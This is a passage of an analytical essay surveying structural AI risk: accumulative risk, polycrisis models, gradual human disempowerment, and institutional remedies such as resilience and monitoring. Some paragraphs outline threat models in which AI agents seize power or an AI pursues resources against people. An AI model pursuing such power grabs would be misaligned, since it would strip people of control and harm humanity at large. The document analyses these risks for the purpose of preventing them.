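Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Propaganda and fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers get in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

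This scenario also includes some dangerous systems. A test of hacking ability would probably flag an AI system that could disable the power grids of three continents. But a healthier society might restore power and recover, so the less capable systems that had already weakened society's defences also contributed to the harm.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can reach every country, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most societies kept working and recovered.

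Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes in more detail how the harms might combine. He assumes that, at least initially, power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless goals. In this model, AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the individual harms, and the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

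The second claim rests on four ways in which one harm can weaken a society's response to others:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes it harder to govern.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust governments and hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it hard to agree on what is wrong.

Suppose two harms would each do 10 units of damage on its own. If the first leaves a society so weak that the second does twice as much damage, the total is 30 instead of 20.

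Bales describes three ways this could become an existential threat. A few people or states could gain lasting control. Competition could lead powerful groups to hand most of their decisions to AI. Or AI agents could seize power, which would take less ability than usual because people would already have given them so much power. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out helpful interactions, such as a frightening accident that leads to better regulation, so the model cannot show whether the harms would outgrow the remedies.

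### Does generality return as a condition?

Defenders of the AGI concept have a strong reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument assumes something close to AGI. The argument depends on AI being unlike earlier machines. A calculator did the arithmetic but left people to judge when to use it, and workers displaced by past technologies could move to other tasks. Workers lose that option only when machines can do "the full range of human cognitive tasks", which is close to a definition of AGI. Critch also put the danger after AGI in a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, giving a 50% chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise describes a world in which AGI already exists.

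However, the condition applies to AI as a whole. Ten thousand narrow services could together do nearly all paid work without ever combining into a patchwork AGI, so people waiting for the first general system might never see one. The need for people can also fall a long way without reaching zero. Even without AI, oil revenue has freed some governments from depending on taxpayers. Those governments still need human soldiers and police, so automating the security forces could matter more than automating most other jobs.

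The process may also begin with ordinary chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use them, argues that people working alone will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams win because they are faster, but the AI distorts their human members' judgement, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

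Sudden structural disasters may require even less capable AI. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically. One malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people decide to launch because of a false report from the system, with the same result. Such a detector could be very narrow. Generality therefore seems necessary for AI to replace nearly all human labour, but not for every structural catastrophe.

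### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption and that people won't challenge it. A reader of Critch's post similarly doubts that the economy always adopts the most efficient option, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can object. Resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI, are some evidence for these criticisms (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

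Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but doubt it will last. Companies that profit from AI can use their profits to influence governments and public opinion, and a country that gives up the economic benefits may lose power to countries that do not. The examples of resistance show that people can delay automation in particular fields, but not that they could keep doing so under these pressures.

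*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. But people could keep these rights and lose the power behind them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a formal model to examine how long institutions could protect people from an AI that wants the resources they have. The protection lasts only while:

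$$\text{AI's dependence on people} + \text{AI's cost of conflict} > \text{share people need}$$

If the dependence is worth 8, the loss from conflict is 5 and people need 10, they are safe because 8 plus 5 is more than 10. If the dependence falls to 4, the total is only 9 and they are not safe. Economic growth helps by shrinking the share that people need, but they will always need some land, food and energy. An institution strong enough to restrain the AI might protect them, but their safety would then depend on whoever controlled the institution. Unlike the services in Case E, the AI in this model has wants of its own, but the same reasoning can apply to a small group of people who control AI and care little about everyone else.

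Other critics reject the premises. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) denies that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If that is right, institutions would still need people. AI Impacts knows of no case in which destructive competition had an existential outcome, and suggests that AI could also reduce such competition. For example, rivals might have less reason to start an arms race if they knew exactly who was ahead. These objections give good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but the lack of precedents is only weak reassurance because no society has ever been able to do without human labour.

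### Which system should anyone restrict?

A concept of danger that covers a whole society does badly on the test of exclusion. Every service in Case E contributes a little to the outcome, and if a regulator banned one, a competitor's would replace it. The concept also doesn't help a laboratory decide whether to release its next model.

The structural writers reply that the remedy lies mainly in institutions. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence people still have, using measures such as labour's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also propose faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They acknowledge that nobody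 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, along with central oversight of advanced AI. Bales suggests focusing on preventing extreme concentrations of power.

These proposals would restrict some of the roles AI can fill rather than particular models. Kulveit and colleagues mention compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI's ownership of assets. A government could allow a model to translate documents but forbid the same model to command police. Officials could also check some of the warning signs in advance, since they already measure labour's share of the economy. But nobody knows how far that share could fall before people's loss of influence became irreversible.

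Kapoor and colleagues also focus on institutions in a position they published in November 2026. It develops the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet instead of to a separate species. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect slow-moving organisations to determine how quickly this happens. They consider existing institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster.

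They also want resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI risks. They call it the most neglected defence today. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they think that giving models the right goals and limiting their spread will not be enough. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI progress, although they agree that a slower pace can provide valuable time.

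They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about what happens to slow organisations. People will have time to reform human organisations if those organisations set the pace, but may have little time if competitors that remove people from their decisions can overtake the slower ones.

Resilience is a good response to accumulative risk and polycrisis, because a country that can quickly restore its power supply may stop a blackout from leading to a war. It works less well against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anything breaking down. A fully automated state might withstand mass protests as well as it withstands cyberattacks and epidemics, leaving its citizens no way to change it.
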